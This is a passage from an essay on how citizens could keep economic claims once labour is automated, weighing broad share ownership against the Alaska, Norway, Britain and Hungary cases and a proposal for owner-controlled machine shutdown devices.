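Supporters of broad ownership reply that the owners could defend it politically. If every adult received shares while votes and labour still mattered, a politician who wanted to take the shares would face millions of owners with a common interest in keeping them. Trammell and Ho add that spreading ownership might also protect non-owners, because nobody could then concentrate enough drones and robots to dominate everyone else. They compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from an oppressive state.

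This is also a reason not to hand out cash and let people buy shares. Some would spend it all because they trusted the next payment to arrive, and people deciding how many shares to buy would ignore the protection those shares gave to others. Acting early matters because there will probably be more technical ways to give people control later, but fewer that are politically possible.

The reply is persuasive while elections still constrain governments. It is less persuasive about later years, because a million shareholders cannot defend their shared interest if they are unable to strike, fight or remove a government. Even now, people who hold the same asset do not always stay united.

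### How hard each claim is to take away

Alaska has run the best-known experiment in shared ownership. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which the legislature sets by ordinary law.

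Alaskans strongly defended the dividend in a 1999 advisory vote, when about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend each year and that the governor may veto it. In 2018, voters elected a governor who promised larger dividends, but the legislature has continued to pay less than the old formula would give. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have paid.

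The principal has remained in the fund. Alaska's experience therefore suggests that a constitution can protect an asset for decades while the payments from it remain easy to cut. Residents had votes and jobs throughout, so a loss of economic leverage does not explain the cut.

This may be partly because equal shares do not give people the same interests. Suppose Alaska needs $1,000 per person, average income is $50,000, and the state can either cut the dividend or impose a 2% income tax. The cut would take $1,000 from everyone, so someone who earns $20,000 would prefer to pay $400 in tax, while someone who earns $200,000 and would owe $4,000 would prefer the cut. Giving everyone a share of AI companies would likewise not unite people if some also owned much more.

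Norway's parliament spends some of the returns from the country's sovereign wealth fund on public services, and the fund pays no dividend to individuals. The Ministry of Finance owns the fund on behalf of the people, and a unit of the central bank invests the money and votes the shares. A political guideline limits normal spending to the fund's expected real return, which the government has estimated at 3% a year since 2017. The fund holds roughly $2 trillion for about 5.6 million people, so 3% is more than $10,000 per person a year. Parliament can exceed the limit by a simple majority, and did so during the pandemic, but governments have mostly respected it.

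A Norwegian could not sue for a personal share of the country's sovereign wealth fund. She relies on parliament to protect her interest in it, and parliament also depends on her taxes. The fund invests only abroad, which protects it from a slump at home but makes it depend on other governments. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. A country that lived on foreign AI shares could lose its income in a similar dispute.

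No country has tried universal basic capital on a large scale, but individual savings accounts give some idea of how safe it would be. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave children investment accounts that typically began with £250 from the government. A new government closed the scheme to children born after early January 2011 but left the existing accounts in their owners' names. Personal ownership protected the money already in those accounts, but not the payments that later children would have received.

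Hungary treated much larger accounts differently. In late 2010 its government told about three million members of private pension funds to transfer their savings to the state or stop earning rights to a state pension. Around 97% transferred, and the state gained assets worth about a tenth of annual national income. The savers had jobs, votes and accounts in their own names, and the governing party still won the next election. After full automation, basic capital would have to be very large to support people, so the temptation for a government to take it would be closer to Hungary's than to Britain's.

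These cases suggest that a yearly payment is the easiest claim to reduce. A fund's principal is harder to take if a constitution protects it, and individual title helps most when the accounts are small or the courts are willing to resist the government. None of the cases involves a government that no longer needs its people, but they show that claims can fail even while it still does.

Trammell and Ho consider a more extreme protection, in which each citizen owns particular machines and has a device that can direct them, shut them down or destroy them. This would increase what a ruler could lose from resistance to seizure, even if people produced nothing. The threat to destroy a seized machine would also be easier to believe than many other threats, because the owner has already lost the machine and loses nothing more by destroying it.

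Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to illustrate how far control could go. It would be dangerous, because one angry owner could shut down part of a power grid and hackers could shut down millions of machines at once. A government planning a seizure would also try to disable the switches first. To keep the switches working, people would need engineers or AI systems they could trust to inspect the machines even against government orders.
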